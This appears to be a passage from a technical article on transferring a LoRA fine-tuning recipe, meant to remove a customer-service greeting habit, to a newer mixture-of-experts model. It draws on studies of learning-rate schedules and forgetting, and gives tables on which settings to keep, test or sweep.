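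*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) also tested the remedy, using models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. During pretraining, the learning rate was either lowered in one of several common ways or kept constant after a short warm-up. At 8 billion parameters, the constant-rate model scored 0.8 points below the best of the others before fine-tuning and 1.1 points above it afterwards. At 1 billion, it went from 1.7 points below to 0.3 above, a lead small enough to be noise. Yano and colleagues ran a separate sweep of fine-tuning learning rates for each model, so a badly chosen rate can't explain the reversal.

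The company can't change how its new model was pretrained, but it can choose a lower learning rate for fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at several learning rates. At the same training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general ability. The researchers traced this to step size. Larger steps lower the loss with diminishing returns, while the change in the model's internal representations grows in proportion to the step. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.1 and moves the representations by 1 unit, and a step three times as large lowers the loss by 0.2 and moves them by 3 units. Lowering the loss by 0.6 would then take six small steps, for a total movement of 6 units, or three large steps, for a total of 9. Starting from a sharper model had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

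The same learning rate can therefore give close to the best validation loss on both an old and a new model, yet make the new one lose more of its earlier abilities. This inference goes beyond the experiments, which started from pretrained-only models, but is consistent with them. It would also be another reason why TinyLlama versions with more pretraining rebound faster.

### Moving the house style to a newer model

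The company currently trains a rank-64 adapter with α = 32 on all linear layers of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. It makes two passes over the 5,000 replies at a batch size of 16, with a cosine learning-rate schedule that peaks at 0.001. The company now wants to switch to a newer mixture-of-experts chat model from a family that neither learning-rate study covers.

| Part of the recipe | On the new model | Evidence or inference |
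|---|---|---|
| Rank 64, α = 32, all linear layers | Keep | Evidence for loss, from dense and mixture-of-experts models; inference for greetings |
| Batch size | Keep | Evidence for loss: the best learning rate barely depends on it |
| The 5,000 replies | Keep, in the new model's chat format | Inference: the style is the same, but the new model may have other habits to replace |
| Learning rate | Short test at 0.0003 and 0.001 | Evidence for the range in Llama and Qwen; inference for a new family |
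| Number of epochs | Short test, counting greetings and checking other abilities | Inference from results on other models |
| Target for validation loss | Discard | Evidence: loss is not comparable between families |

Before training, the engineers should measure how often the new model greets customers and record its IFEval score. They need both figures to judge what the fine-tuning does, and they can't use the old model's figures instead.

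Two epochs take 625 steps. The engineers can start one run at each learning rate and compare them after about 190 steps (30%). They should set the schedule for all 625 steps and pause the runs, because the partial runs that predicted final rankings so well in DPO were the first part of full-length runs. Using the same fraction for SFT is an inference from those DPO results. Thirty percent may be too early for LoRA, whose effective learning rate rises during training, so the run at 0.0003 could look worse at step 190 than it will at the end. If the two runs are close, finishing both is safer and takes two full runs, compared with 48 for the original search.

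At the pause, the engineers should have each model reply to a few hundred tickets, including some kinds of request not in the training data. With 200 replies and a greeting rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect that a habit has barely changed but too large to distinguish 3% from 5%.

Several results would mean that the recipe needs a proper search:

| Signal | What to do | Evidence or inference |
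|---|---|---|
| The loss falls and then climbs steeply within the first epoch | Cut the learning rate to a third | Evidence from the unstable runs at 0.003 |
| The better of the two rates is at the edge of the range | Try a rate beyond it | Inference: the best rate may lie outside the range |
| Greetings persist on the training prompts | Train longer or raise the rate before raising the rank | Evidence from implanting false facts; inference for greetings |
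| Greetings are gone, but IFEval has fallen further than it did on the old model | Lower the rate and train again | Evidence from pretrained-only models; inference for chat models |
| The recipe also changes the optimiser or the type of adapter | Sweep the learning rate from the start | Evidence from Muon and the LoRA variants |

An unfamiliar model family calls for caution because it may have no recommended learning rate. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr* function returns a recommended rate only for Llama and Qwen models and gives an error for anything else. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, where the function returns about 0.000286, Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study* advises running a sweep, because the best rate often depends on the task.

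If the old model did better at a learning rate of 0.001 and the new one does clearly better at 0.0003, the engineers also need to reconsider the number of epochs and the balance between removing greetings and keeping other abilities, because both were right for a model that learned at the higher rate. They should run one, two and four epochs at the new rate before they trust the rest of the recipe.
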